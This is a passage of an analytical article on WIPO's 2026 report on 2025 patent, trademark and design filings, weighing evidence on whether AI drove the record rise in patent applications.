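# WIPO's 2026 report and the influence of AI on patent, trademark and design filings

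## What WIPO reported in November 2026 and how it counts filings

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for innovation and intellectual property, the legal rights that people can hold in inventions, brands, designs and creative works. It runs treaties that let applicants seek protection in many countries, and each year it publishes a count of the applications that patent and trademark offices around the world have received. The edition after *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) came out on 18 November 2026 and covers applications from 2025. Patent filings reached a record in 2025, and some of the press credited artificial intelligence (AI). It is hard to say whether AI was responsible, partly because of what WIPO counts and partly because a large share of the applications were still secret.

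The survey covers three main rights. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years and only in the country or region whose office granted it. In return, the owner must disclose how the invention works. Before granting a patent, an examiner compares the application with the prior art, meaning everything already public, to judge whether the invention is new and not obvious. A trademark is a sign, usually a name or a logo, that buyers use to recognise whose product they are looking at. Its owner can keep renewing it for as long as the business uses it. A registered design (called a design patent in the United States) covers how a product looks, such as the shape of a chair or the pattern on a fabric, but not how it works.

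WIPO's headline figures count applications, which the office may refuse or the applicant may abandon. WIPO's *IP Facts and Figures 2025* calls application data the most often used measure of intellectual property activity. This is practical because grants lag behind applications, often by years. The two can also move in opposite directions. Trademark applications rose 4% in 2025, to about 12.2 million, while registrations fell 6.5%, to about 7.8 million, according to 2026 survey figures cited in Domain Brief's *Beim Deutschen Patent- und Markenamt steigen die Markenanmeldungen um ein Fünftel*, an article in a German newsletter on domain names and trademark law.

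Application counts are therefore the right place to look for an early effect of AI on how people file, but they are a poor measure of how much people invent, because a weak application counts as much as a strong one.

### The totals for 2025

Patent applications grew 6% in 2025 to 3.9 million, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2026). Trademark filings grew 4.1% and design filings fell 4.3%, according to *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The table compares these figures with the 2024 figures that WIPO released in November 2025.

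| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 3.7 million | 3.9 million | +4.9% | +6% |
| Classes in trademark applications | 15.2 million | 15.9 million | –0.1% | +4.1% |
| Designs in design applications | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | +2.2% | –4.3% |

Growth rates recalculated from these rounded totals will differ slightly from WIPO's, except for designs, where the gap is large because going from 1.6 to 1.5 million looks like a fall of 6%. WIPO's percentages are the ones to use because they come from the unrounded numbers.

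A record in patent filings is less remarkable than it sounds, because filings have been growing for decades. WIPO's *Patents Highlights* shows applications rising from around 1 million in 1995 to about 2 million in 2010 and 3.55 million in 2023. That is average growth of roughly 4.5% a year, nearly all of it before chatbots could draft patent claims. Applications grew 4.9% in 2024, the fifth annual rise in a row, and the same growth rate in 2025 would still have set a record. Growth in 2025 was unusual only in being about a percentage point higher, which accounts for roughly 40,000 of the total increase of about 220,000 applications. AI may also have contributed to the ordinary growth, and something else may explain the extra point. But the totals fit the claim that AI made the record somewhat bigger better than the claim that AI caused it.

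Trademarks need a different baseline because the pandemic caused large swings in applications. WIPO's *Trademarks highlights* for 2024 reports that applications rose 16.6% in 2020, as businesses rushed to protect new goods and services. Applications dropped 15.7% in 2022, fell again in 2023 and rose only 0.3% in 2024, so the 2025 increase is a recovery from that slump.

The title of WIPO's press release announced a record high for both patent and trademark filings. This is puzzling, because trademark applications are still at least 12% below their 2021 level after a fall of 15.7%, a further fall, and rises of 0.3% and 4%. Xinhua more carefully described the latest rise in trademark applications as the first clear recovery in recent years, to about 5.4% above the pre-pandemic level. It also reported that WIPO attributed the rebound to renewed business activity, with no mention of AI.

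Design filings fell while patent and trademark filings rose. Anyone who says AI helped increase intellectual property filings in general has to explain why it increased patent and trademark filings without visibly increasing design filings.

### What WIPO said about AI

In Xinhua's English report, WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, said that companies are investing in technology-driven growth and countries are embracing innovation, with AI and other digital technologies "accelerating these trends". Xinhua's French version, *Les dépôts mondiaux de demandes de brevet atteignent un niveau record* (2026), describes AI as "reinforcing" the trends. In the agency's Chinese report, *2025年全球专利申请量创新高 中国大幅领先*, Wang (2026) attributes the remark to the survey and writes that the technologies give the trends strong momentum.

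The three versions differ in strength, but all refer to "these trends", meaning investment by companies and governments' enthusiasm for innovation. In none of them did Tang say that AI had raised the number of applications. Readers have to infer that more investment in technology leads to more inventions and brands, and therefore to more filings. That inference is reasonable. Tang did not hedge the remark with a "may" or a "might", but it was vague. Tang did not single out a particular right, describe a mechanism or estimate the size of the effect, and credited AI together with "other digital technologies", which could mean almost anything.

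At least four different states of affairs would make it sound apt:

- Companies may be filing more applications about AI itself, for instance on a way of training a model. Such applications, and the patents that result, are AI-related patents.
- Engineers may be using AI to come up with more inventions in any field, from batteries to drugs. These are AI-assisted inventions.
- Applicants and their attorneys may be using AI to write applications faster, and so filing for things that they would once have let go. These are AI-assisted applications.
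- Subsidies, fees and the business cycle may have done most of the work, with AI as a popular topic in the background.

An increase in filings would mean more technology if AI is mainly helping people invent, but it could mean only more paperwork if AI is mainly helping them prepare applications. Policy and research would take different directions in the two cases.

WIPO had been more specific eight months earlier about a much smaller set of filings, the international applications made under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). The treaty, which WIPO administers, lets an applicant file one international application and choose later in which countries to seek a patent. The *WIPO report on filings in 2025* (2026), a March notice on the website of Bosnia and Herzegovina's intellectual property institute, gives the PCT total for 2025 as 275,900, up 0.7%. WIPO attributed the increase partly to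 busy filing in information and communication technology. Digital communication was the largest category, with 11.1% of published PCT applications, and semiconductors were among the fastest growing. WIPO added that investment in AI and its deployment were "helping to fuel this growth".

WIPO's reasoning is roughly that companies building and installing AI need chips and networks, so they apply for patents on them. This explanation concerns what people are patenting and has no bearing on whether they used AI to invent or to draft applications. WIPO hedged it with "partly" and "helping", and offered it for a rise of about 1,900 PCT applications, or 0.7%. Patent filings worldwide rose by about 220,000, or 6%. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a PCT application enters the world count only when the applicant takes it to national offices, usually a year or more later. WIPO's explanation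 for the PCT rise does not automatically apply to the worldwide rise.

Directors general comment on the survey every year, customarily in encouraging terms, and Tang's remark follows that custom. In the November 2025 press release, Tang tied the growth in filings to strong confidence in the intellectual property system and to the efforts of governments, with WIPO's support. Tang did not report a test of any cause in either year's remark, and there is no sign that he meant to.

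Some coverage made a stronger claim than Tang's remark. *Pedidos globais de patentes batem recordes impulsionados pela IA* (2026), published by Executive Digest from a story by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, has a headline that translates as "Global patent applications break records driven by AI". In its first sentence, the rise of technologies such as AI only "contributed" to the record of 3.9 million. Both versions differ from Tang's words as Xinhua reported them, which linked AI to trends in investment and innovation, not to the number of patent applications. Lusa's reporter may have had a fuller statement from Geneva.

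Other outlets did not present the figures as a story about AI. Xinhua led with China, and Domain Brief's article on the trademark figures doesn't mention AI. WIPO's press release named India in its title for passing 100,000 patent applications in a year, and the accompanying one-sentence summary reported the record without giving a cause.

### Classes, offices and estimates

WIPO counts trademark filings by the classes of goods and services they cover, which applicants choose from an international list of 45. Some offices accept one application for many classes, while others require a separate application for each. A coffee company that wants to protect its name for coffee, clothing and cafés would file one application in the first kind of office and three in the second, for the same protection. WIPO counts three in both cases. It counts individual designs for the same reason, since some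 offices allow several in one application. According to the foreword of WIPO's *2025年世界知识产权指标* (2025), the previous year's survey under its Chinese title, the 1.22 million design applications in 2024 contained 1.6 million designs.

Trademark filings can rise or fall in the same year depending on whether one counts applications or classes. For 2024, WIPO reported that applications rose 0.3%, by about 29,000, while the class count fell 0.1%. In 2025 the two measures rose by similar amounts, 4% and 4.1%, so the recovery does not depend on the unit. The similar growth is also weak evidence that AI tools did not lead applicants to claim many more classes per application, since that should have made the class count grow noticeably faster.

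WIPO makes no such adjustment for patents. It counts each application at each office, so an invention filed at five offices appears five times. Researchers who want to count inventions group these applications into patent families, one for each invention. In 2023, applicants from outside the office's territory filed 1.02 million applications, or 28.8% of the world total, and most of these presumably repeated an application already filed at home. The non-resident share has fallen from 38.2% in 2009, mainly because filings by Chinese residents in China grew so much.

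Repeat filings also obscure when an invention was first filed. By treaty, an applicant who files at home has 12 months to file for the same invention abroad and keep the original date. An applicant who uses the PCT usually has about 30 months before having to go to national offices. WIPO's total for 2025 thus includes applications for inventions that AI use in 2025 could not have influenced. Their owners first filed in 2024 or, in some cases, as far back as the second half of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

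The totals can be broken down by country in two ways. A count by office records where applications were filed, while a count by origin records where applicants live and includes their filings at home and abroad. The roughly 1.58 million patent applications that WIPO credited to applicants in China in 2022, for example, include both. The two counts can differ widely, as Germany's trademark figures for 2025 show. Domain Brief reported that the number of classes in applications to the German office rose 19.9%, while the number that German applicants sought worldwide rose 10.3%. Domestic applicants contributed 11.4 percentage points of the 19.9% rise and foreign applicants 8.5, with China accounting for 60.9% of the foreign applicants' classes. The German office named demand from China as the main reason for its increase. Much of the growth at the office therefore can't be attributed to German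 start-ups using AI writing tools.

World totals are also partly estimates. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2025) drew on statistics from around 150 national and regional offices, so a world total needs some allowance for the offices not covered. WIPO reported "an estimated" 11.7 million trademark applications in 2024, and Wang also called the 15.9 million classes of 2025 an estimate. The gaps probably matter little for patents, because applicants from five countries (China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany) filed about 3.3 million of the 3.9 million applications. A small office that sends its numbers late cannot change that total much.

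The later corrections that are visible are also small. In November 2025 WIPO reported that the number of trademark classes filed fell by 0.1% in 2024. A year later, Xinhua's account of the new survey gave growth of 0.1% for the same year, probably because offices had sent in better figures in the meantime. A correction of that size can turn a slight fall into a slight rise, which is a reason to ignore changes of a fraction of a percent, but it is too small to cast doubt on a rise of 6%.

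### Why the content of the 2025 applications was still hidden

Most patent offices publish an application about 18 months after its first filing date, and until then outsiders cannot read what it claims. When WIPO released its survey, applications first filed up to about 18 May 2025 were public under this rule. Those first filed in the remaining seven and a half months of the year were still secret, unless the applicant had asked for early publication or the office had granted the patent unusually fast. An application first filed on 31 December 2025 should be published at the end of June 2027. WIPO must also have stopped collecting data some time before November, when even fewer of the year's applications were public.

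The 2025 applications that were public by November 2026 were also a skewed sample, leaning towards older inventions. The 18 months before publication run from the first filing anywhere, so a foreign application from late 2025 that repeats a domestic one from 2024 is published sooner than a new application filed the same day. The applications most likely to show the effect of 2025's AI tools were mostly still unpublished.

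This delay is probably why WIPO's breakdown by technology stopped at 2024. Xinhua reported that computer technology was the largest field that year, with 13% of all published patent applications. It also reported about 613,000 applications in green technologies, up 8.8%, based on a new counting method. Energy storage, which includes batteries, made up 17.4% of those, ahead of smart energy and grids at 15.2% and air pollution control at 11.8%. Nobody had such figures for all of 2025. If WIPO keeps to the same timetable, it will publish them in its late 2027 edition. Even then, the figure for computer technology will not isolate AI, because the category includes a great deal of unrelated computing.

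In November 2026, WIPO knew how many patent applications had been filed in 2025, which offices had received them and where the applicants lived. It could not yet know what most of the year's new inventions were about, because those applications had not been published. Anyone who then attributed the 6% rise to AI-related patents was either extrapolating from 2024 and earlier or relying on the early months of 2025. The extrapolation may well prove right, but it is a forecast of what the unpublished applications contain.

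Once a patent application is published, anyone can read whether the invention is an AI technique or uses one. The text does not normally record whether an engineer used a model to help find the idea or an attorney had one write the first draft. Trademark applications become public much sooner, often within weeks, but their classes show only what the applicant sells, such as software or shoes, and not whether a person or an AI model filled in the form.

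## The view that AI is a growing share of what is being patented

The simplest way for AI to raise the number of patent applications is for companies to apply for patents on AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have invested heavily in AI models and in the chips, networks, data centres and software that the models run on. Some of this investment funds research that produces inventions worth patenting. AI also has uses in almost every industry, so a bank with a new chatbot or an electricity company with a new way of forecasting demand may also have an invention to patent. Research often takes a year or two to lead to applications, so those from a boom that began in 2023 should be reaching patent offices in large numbers by 2025.

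WIPO has come closer to endorsing this explanation than any other. In March 2026 it linked AI investment to international filings on chips and networks. Tang later said that large companies in finance, telecommunications and infrastructure were now filing patents on generative AI alongside the technology companies, in a statement republished by Belarus's intellectual property centre (NCIP, 2026). The explanation is also easier to check than the ones about how people use AI, because researchers can count the published patents on AI. Those counts are large and growing quickly, but it is harder to work out how much of the 6% rise in applications AI patents account for.

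### WIPO's count of generative AI patents

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, computer code or other content. In *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), WIPO counted about 14,000 patent families on generative AI published in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The number doubled in 2025, compared with average growth of 43% a year since 2014.

WIPO had to develop its own method for finding generative AI patents because the classification system that patent offices use had no proper class for them. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report*, the 2024 study whose method the new one reuses, describes two stages. Analysts first searched broadly, looking for terms such as "generative adversarial network" in titles, abstracts and claims, often only within machine learning classes, and running about a hundred prompts through an AI search tool. They then trained BERT, a language model that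 Google introduced in 2018, on examples of generative AI patents and near misses, and used it to identify which of the search results were about generative AI.

On a test sample, 80% of the patents BERT accepted were about generative AI (a precision of 0.8), and it accepted 90% of those it should have (a recall of 0.9). The two errors partly cancel. If both rates still held in 2025, about 30,200 of the 37,808 families were about generative AI and BERT wrongly rejected about 3,400 others, for a true total near 33,600. An error of that size is too small to undermine the finding that the number doubled.

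Inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the families published in 2024 and 2025, or about 76%. Applicants from China also had nearly 70% of patent families on all subjects in 2022, according to WIPO, so China's lead is not specific to AI. Families with inventors in the United States rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025. Families with inventors in Japan rose from 398 to 3,835 over the same period, mostly because of SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group that accounts for nearly 3,000 families.

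SoftBank is now the largest owner of generative AI patent families. The Chinese internet company Tencent follows with 2,702, the insurer Ping An with 2,240 and the search company Baidu with 1,902. State Grid, China's main electricity network company, has 1,144, slightly more than Google's parent company, Alphabet. The high ranking of an insurer and an electricity company is decent evidence for Tang's point about who is filing.

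The best-known AI laboratories have filed few patent applications. OpenAI had 35 filings worldwide as of late 2025, which WIPO takes as a sign that it relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. According to *IFI Insights* (2026), from the American patent data company IFI CLAIMS, Anthropic filed eight applications in 2025 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has no patents on its technology. The number of AI patents is therefore only loosely connected to progress in AI.

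Most generative AI patent families are also filed in only one country. About 9% of those published in 2025 had been filed in a second, which WIPO treats as a sign of commercial value because filing abroad is expensive. These international families grew by 71% between 2023 and 2025, while generative AI families as a whole grew by about 170%. The comparison slightly understates the growth of international families, because newer families have had less time to be filed abroad. It still suggests that much of the overall growth came from inventions that their owners did not consider worth protecting abroad, at least not yet.

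### From generative AI to all AI

Growth in generative AI patents is too small to explain the record on its own. The number of generative AI patent families grew by about 18,900 in 2025, which is under 9% of the roughly 220,000 extra applications.

AI as a whole could be large enough. The 37,808 generative AI families published in 2025 made up 8.7% of all AI-related families, up from 6.1% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2017. That implies about 435,000 AI-related families in 2025, consistent with WIPO's total of "more than 435,000". WIPO gives only the percentage for 2023, but dividing about 14,000 generative AI families by 6.1% gives about 230,000 AI-related families. Both inputs are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 220,000 to 240,000.

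On these numbers, AI-related patent families grew by about 205,000 in two years, and generative AI contributed about 24,000 of that, or roughly an eighth. Most of the growth must have come from other kinds of AI, such as programs that recognise images or predict when a machine will fail. ChatGPT may have encouraged companies to invest in those too, but most people don't think of them when they hear that AI is driving patents.

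The base figures for AI-related families look possible, though high. WIPO's annual survey counted 2.17 million patent families on all subjects in 2022. Against that total, AI-related families would have risen from about 11% to about 20% of all inventions in two years. The 20% would be somewhat lower if the total has grown since 2022.

IFI CLAIMS counted 209,518 AI applications worldwide in 2025, less than half of WIPO's count of families, even though each family contains at least one application. Both counts use IFI CLAIMS's patent data, so the gap probably comes mainly from different definitions of AI. IFI CLAIMS classed 23% of its AI applications, or about 48,000, as generative AI, which is more than WIPO found.

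IFI CLAIMS describes the 209,518 as applications filed in 2025. It published the figure in July 2026, when most new applications from 2025 were still secret, so the number is either an incomplete count of filings or a count of applications published in 2025.

*AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a July release from IFI CLAIMS, reports that offices granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83% in three years. Because grants lag behind applications, the increase is good evidence that AI patenting was growing well before 2025, but it has little bearing on how many applications people filed that year. In the United States, AI grants were about 7% below their 2023 level.

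Both organisations found the fastest growth in the newest technology. For IFI CLAIMS this was agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Patent applications for agentic AI in the United States rose 40% in 2025 and made up 15% of AI applications there. Worldwide, they made up 9% of AI applications, or about 19,000, so even very fast growth adds little to a total of 3.9 million. Axios's *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) gave 15% as the worldwide share, but IFI CLAIMS's own report gives it as the US share.

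### Matching published families to applications filed

WIPO's figures for AI and its figure for all applications cover different years and use different units, so simply dividing one by the other would not give AI's share of applications.

The year matters more, because under the usual 18-month delay, a family published in 2025 began with an application filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. WIPO had already counted those applications in its totals for 2023 and 2024. SoftBank, for example, filed virtually all of its families in 2023, and they were published in 2025. The doubling of generative AI families in 2025 therefore mostly reflects applications filed one or two years earlier. Some applicants ask for early publication, so some of the 2025 families may have been filed later, and some led to further applications abroad that year. But the doubling cannot have directly caused most of the 2025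 rise.

The units differ because WIPO counts a family once, however many applications it contains. Dividing the 3.55 million applications of 2023 by the 2.17 million families of 2022 gives about 1.6 applications per family. The ratio should be closer to one for generative AI, because so few of its families include applications in a second country. Converting families into applications would raise the estimates for AI somewhat but would not change the overall conclusion.

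If the published counts are a guide to the unpublished ones, we can estimate how many extra applications AI supplied in 2025. The estimate depends heavily on which count we use.

| Measure | Extra AI patents in a year | Compared with 220,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI families, 2024 to 2025 (WIPO) | 18,900 | 9% |
| AI applications, at their ten-year average growth of 29% (IFI CLAIMS) | 47,000 | 21% |
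| AI-related families, average yearly rise from 2023 to 2025 (from WIPO's shares) | 103,000 | 47% |
| AI-related families first filed in 2025, if growth continued at 38% a year (from WIPO's shares) | 190,000 | 86% |

Each row treats one family as one application and assumes that every AI application was additional to what people would have filed anyway.

The last row is the most favourable to the view that AI patents produced the record, because it extends the growth in published families to applications filed in 2025. On that assumption, AI-related families would rise from about 510,000 first filed in 2024 to about 700,000 first filed in 2025, or roughly 30% of the world's inventions that year. That share is hard to believe unless the category includes a lot of ordinary software, so the lower rows of the table deserve more suspicion than the upper ones.

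WIPO's figures on fields of technology provide a check that doesn't depend on how AI is defined. Xinhua reported that computer technology made up 13% of applications published in 2024. If the 3.7 million applications filed that year had the same breakdown, about 480,000 were in computer technology. The field would have had to grow by about 46% in 2025 to account for all 220,000 extra applications. To account for half of them, it would have had to grow by about 23%, which is fast but not implausible for a booming field.

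The computer technology category is an imperfect measure of AI. It includes unrelated computing and leaves out many uses of AI. For example, examiners may class an AI system for reading X-rays under medical technology. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents and European technology policy, notes that applications of AI extend well beyond information technology and electronics. This would explain why WIPO found nearly as many AI-related families as there are applications in all of computer technology.

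Computer technology accounted for 15.2% of published applications from China in 2021–2023, 14.2% of those from the United States and 10.1% of those from South Korea, according to WIPO's *Patents and utility models*. China's total filings rose in 2024 while those of the United States fell, so a high share in computing does not guarantee growth in total filings.

### Chips, networks and data centres

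Counts of AI patents can also understate AI's influence on patent filings. A company that designs a faster network switch because AI data centres need one may not mention AI in its application, and neither WIPO nor IFI CLAIMS would necessarily count it as an AI patent.

International applications under the PCT show some sign of this. According to WIPO, digital communication and semiconductors each grew 6.1% in 2025, the fastest growth among the ten largest fields, while the total barely grew. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) shows that the wider sector of electrical engineering, which includes computing, communication and chips, rose from 35% of published PCT applications in 2015 to 41.1% in 2025.

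Much of that shift must have other causes. Companies were filing large numbers of patents on smartphones and 5G networks long before ChatGPT, and chips that are useful for AI are often useful for other things. IFI CLAIMS has analysed more than 59,000 patents on data centres, but data centres also run email and online shops. It is much easier to tell from a patent what an invention does than why someone paid for the research. AI infrastructure has probably contributed to the shift, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

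### Broad definitions and new labels

There is no agreed list of AI patents, and the gap between WIPO's and IFI CLAIMS's figures shows how much the figures depend on what counts as AI. In *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025), the OECD proposed another method, which combines patent classes with a list of AI terms that analysts can update as the vocabulary changes.

Even WIPO's narrower category of generative AI includes patents that few people would call generative AI. The *Patent Landscape Report* prints examples that WIPO chose for each area in which people use the technology. One, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a method of teaching music that plots a learner's singing against a reference recording. Its abstract does not mention AI. Another, from the engineering company ABB, uses neural networks to predict how a process in an industrial plant will behave.

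A broad definition inflates the level of AI patenting more than its growth, as long as the definition stays the same. Changes in how companies describe their software distort growth more. A company that once described its software as a statistical model for predicting sales may now describe the same software as AI. This raises the number of AI patents but not the total number of applications, because the company would have filed anyway.

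Applicants do change their vocabulary. The clearest case in WIPO's study involves autoregressive models, which generate a sequence by predicting each item from the ones before it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are one type. WIPO found relatively weak growth in patents on autoregressive models and suggested that applicants were now writing "large language model" instead. This change only moves patents between categories within generative AI, but applicants probably follow fashion in their wording elsewhere too.

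WIPO's search method may also count some patents that mention AI only because it is fashionable. For most types of model, WIPO searched only the title, abstract and claims. For large language models, it also searched the full description, where applicants often list optional ways to carry out an invention. A patent on a booking system might turn up because its description mentions that a language model could handle the customer's request. The search did require a relevant patent class or technology tag, and BERT should have removed some of these cases afterwards. Still, families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025, an increase equal to more than half of the growth in all generative AI families, so false matches in this category would distort the overall count the most.

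But relabelling is unlikely to be the main reason for the growth. Patents on generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which two neural networks compete to produce convincing images, also more than doubled, from 2,370 families in 2023 to 5,245 in 2025. The technique was no longer fashionable by then, so applicants had little reason to use its name for other inventions. Large language models were also a real change in technology, so one would expect patents on them to be rare before 2023 and common afterwards.

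### Whether AI patents replace other patents

Even if every AI patent in these counts is genuine, the total number of applications does not have to rise. A company has a limited number of engineers and a limited budget for patent attorneys. If it moves 50 engineers from camera lenses to image-generating software, it will probably file more patents on AI and fewer on lenses. AI adds to the total only if it leads to additional research, for example by attracting money that would not otherwise have gone into research, or if AI work yields more patents per engineer than the work it replaced.

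Something like this seems to have happened earlier in the decade. WIPO counted 2.17 million patent families on all subjects in 2022, less than 1% more than in 2020. If AI applications grew in those years at IFI CLAIMS's ten-year average of 29%, they rose by roughly 39,000, about twice the growth in all families, so patenting on other subjects must have declined. This comparison is rough because it mixes applications with families and uses an average growth rate, and it can't show that AI caused the decline.

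The United States is a harder test for the view that AI patents drive the total, because it has most of the leading AI companies. Applicants based there filed 501,831 applications worldwide in 2024 and 489,766 in 2025, a fall of 2.4% despite the AI boom. IFI CLAIMS reported a steeper drop at the American patent office, where applications fell 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019. However, a count made so soon after the year ended can cover only published applications, most of which were filed before 2025.

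An AI boom was not enough to raise the American patent total, and whether AI crowded out other American patents again depends on which count is used. WIPO found that American patent families on generative AI nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, as one would expect if companies were moving research from other subjects to AI. But IFI CLAIMS found that American applications on AI as a whole had levelled off over the past couple of years. If so, generative AI may mostly have displaced older kinds of AI, and the fall in other applications needs a different explanation.

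Displacement cannot have been complete everywhere, because the world total rose. AI was also not the only growing subject. Green technology applications rose by 8.8% in 2024, or about 50,000, while applications on all subjects rose by about 170,000. Some of those green applications, such as ones on smart electricity grids, probably also involve AI, but the largest group was energy storage, where much of the research is on battery chemistry.

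## The view that AI helps people invent more

Researchers may use AI to discover a new battery material without mentioning AI in the patent application. Counts of AI-related patents would miss most inventions like this. If AI lets the same researchers invent more, patent applications can rise without companies moving anyone out of other research.

There is decent evidence that American companies patented more after they adopted AI in the late 2010s. The evidence for 2025 is much weaker. Applicants also have good legal reasons not to mention AI's part in an invention, so their applications provide little evidence of its influence.

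### How AI could speed up invention

Much research involves searching through far more possibilities than anyone can test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and changing any of them creates a new variant. For two proteins of 317 and 513 amino acids, OpenAI put the number of possible variants at around 1 followed by a thousand zeros. A leading academic project had tested a few thousand variants of the smaller one. An AI model trained on earlier experiments can generate new candidates and rank them by how likely they are to work. Researchers then make and test only the highest-ranked candidates, and fewer of their experiments fail.

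How much this helps depends on how researchers spend their time. Suppose a chemist spends 40% of each project choosing candidates and 60% making and testing them. If AI made the choosing ten times faster, a project would take 64% as long, and the chemist could finish about 56% more projects a year. Even instant choosing would raise that to only 67%. But if AI's choices were also good enough to halve the time spent making and testing candidates, the chemist could finish nearly three times as many projects. Making predictions more accurate can therefore help more than making them faster. More finished projects should yield more patentable results, though a company still has to decide whether each is worth the cost of an application.

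### A battery material, from model to patent application

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used AI to look for solid electrolytes, the materials that would carry charged atoms through a new kind of battery. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search. The team generated 32.6 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and AI models predicted that about 590,000 would be stable. Further AI filters and slower physics simulations cut the list to 147 that should conduct lithium well. The team then dropped materials that were too expensive, stiff or dense. This left 23, including 18 whose compositions nobody had reported before. The computing took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines.

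The laboratory results were less impressive. The chemists tried to make four compounds, but their attempts at three of them all produced the same known material. The fourth, which contains both sodium and lithium, seemed to have the predicted structure but conducted poorly. Simulations had predicted a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature. The team measured about a fiftieth of that at 100°C, and the material should conduct even less when cooler.

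Microsoft still applied for a patent based on the project, which Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, use as an example of AI-assisted research. They report that the whole process took less than nine months, while such a search would typically take years. The screening took less than 80 hours, so nearly all of that time must have gone on other work, including the laboratory tests.

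The application covers the compositions the search found. One application can cover a series of related materials, so ten times as many promising materials need not lead to ten times as many applications. But a material can be new and not obvious without outperforming the best one on the market, so AI could raise patent filings well before it improves any batteries.

### The discredited materials study

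The best-known evidence that AI increases patenting is *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a paper that nobody should rely on. It described an experiment at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company, which supposedly gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in three waves from May 2022, and picked at random which teams got it first. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product prototypes reportedly rose by 17%.

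This would have been close to the ideal study, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the better scientists were the first to take up AI, and Toner-Rodgers counted patent filings directly.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper by Toner-Rodgers, a former doctoral student who had already left the university. MIT asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper for their guidance, added that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. They spoke out because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science.

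Citing privacy law, MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong. The 39% figure is no evidence either way on whether AI increases patenting, and any forecast that depends on it needs redoing.

### Companies that adopted AI

Without that paper, the best evidence is about companies rather than individual inventors. Acharya and colleagues tracked the patent applications of 2,600 listed American companies from 2011 to 2021. They used a commercial database of software installations to find when each company first installed an AI product, such as TensorFlow, a toolkit for building machine learning models. About 20% of the companies installed one, the earliest in 2016.

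The researchers then compared changes in patenting at companies that adopted AI with changes over the same years at companies that had not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between companies as well as trends that affect all of them. Three years after adoption, the adopters produced about 19.1% more patents relative to the other companies. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before adoption, which counts against the idea that companies adopted AI because their research was already accelerating.

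Something else could still have changed at the same time, such as a new chief executive who bought AI software and also pushed for more patents. To deal with this, the researchers looked for something that would make a company more likely to adopt AI but have no other effect on its patenting. They used the company's ties, as of 2010, to universities strong in AI research, measured by where its science and engineering staff came from. The result held up, but engineers from those universities may be good at inventing with or without AI, and the researchers' adjustment for hiring from top-ten universities only partly deals with that.

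The increase included patents unrelated to AI, so it is evidence that AI helps people invent and not just that companies are patenting their AI. Patents per inventor also rose. However, companies spent more on research and hired more inventors after adopting AI, so some of the 19.1% increase probably came from having more people.

The database shows which companies had installed AI, but not whether their researchers used it. A retailer, for example, might have bought it to forecast sales. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the three-year estimate must come from companies that adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. Those companies may have been unusually well placed to benefit. Because the study counts only patents that were later granted, it could also miss a surge in weak applications, which WIPO would count.

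If the 19.1% carried over to today's tools, the effect would be large enough to matter. The gap between adopters and other companies became clear about two years after adoption, so companies that took up AI in the rush of 2023 might have shown an effect in 2025. It is easy to believe that AI produced the extra percentage point or so by which growth beat its usual rate, because companies responsible for only about 6% of world applications would have had to go from no effect to the full effect within the year. It is hard to believe that AI produced the whole 6% rise in applications, which would have required the same change at companies responsible for about 31% of the world total.

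*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites a study of French companies by Calvino and Fontanelli, who found that AI users were more productive largely because productive companies were the ones that adopted AI. The paper notes one exception, companies that developed their own AI. The French finding concerns productivity, not patents, but the same kind of selection could inflate estimates of AI's effect on patents.

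The fall in American applicants' filings in 2025 is also evidence against this view. If AI raised their output by close to 19%, something else must have reduced it by more.

AI might also raise trademark filings by helping companies develop more products that need names. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) reports that start-ups with more AI capability later released more products, both software and physical goods. The study measured capability partly by job advertisements, social media articles and news reports about AI, so companies that were good at publicity may have scored higher. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) tested trademarks directly and found no significant relationship between a company's AI capability and its later trademarks. A link appeared only when capability was combined with how ready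 the company's field was for AI, and in one of the two versions of the analysis it was only marginally significant.

### AlphaFold and the limits of faster science

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 makes it easier to test whether AI causes people to invent more, because it arrived so suddenly. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which researchers otherwise have to determine by experiments that can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained free access to predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

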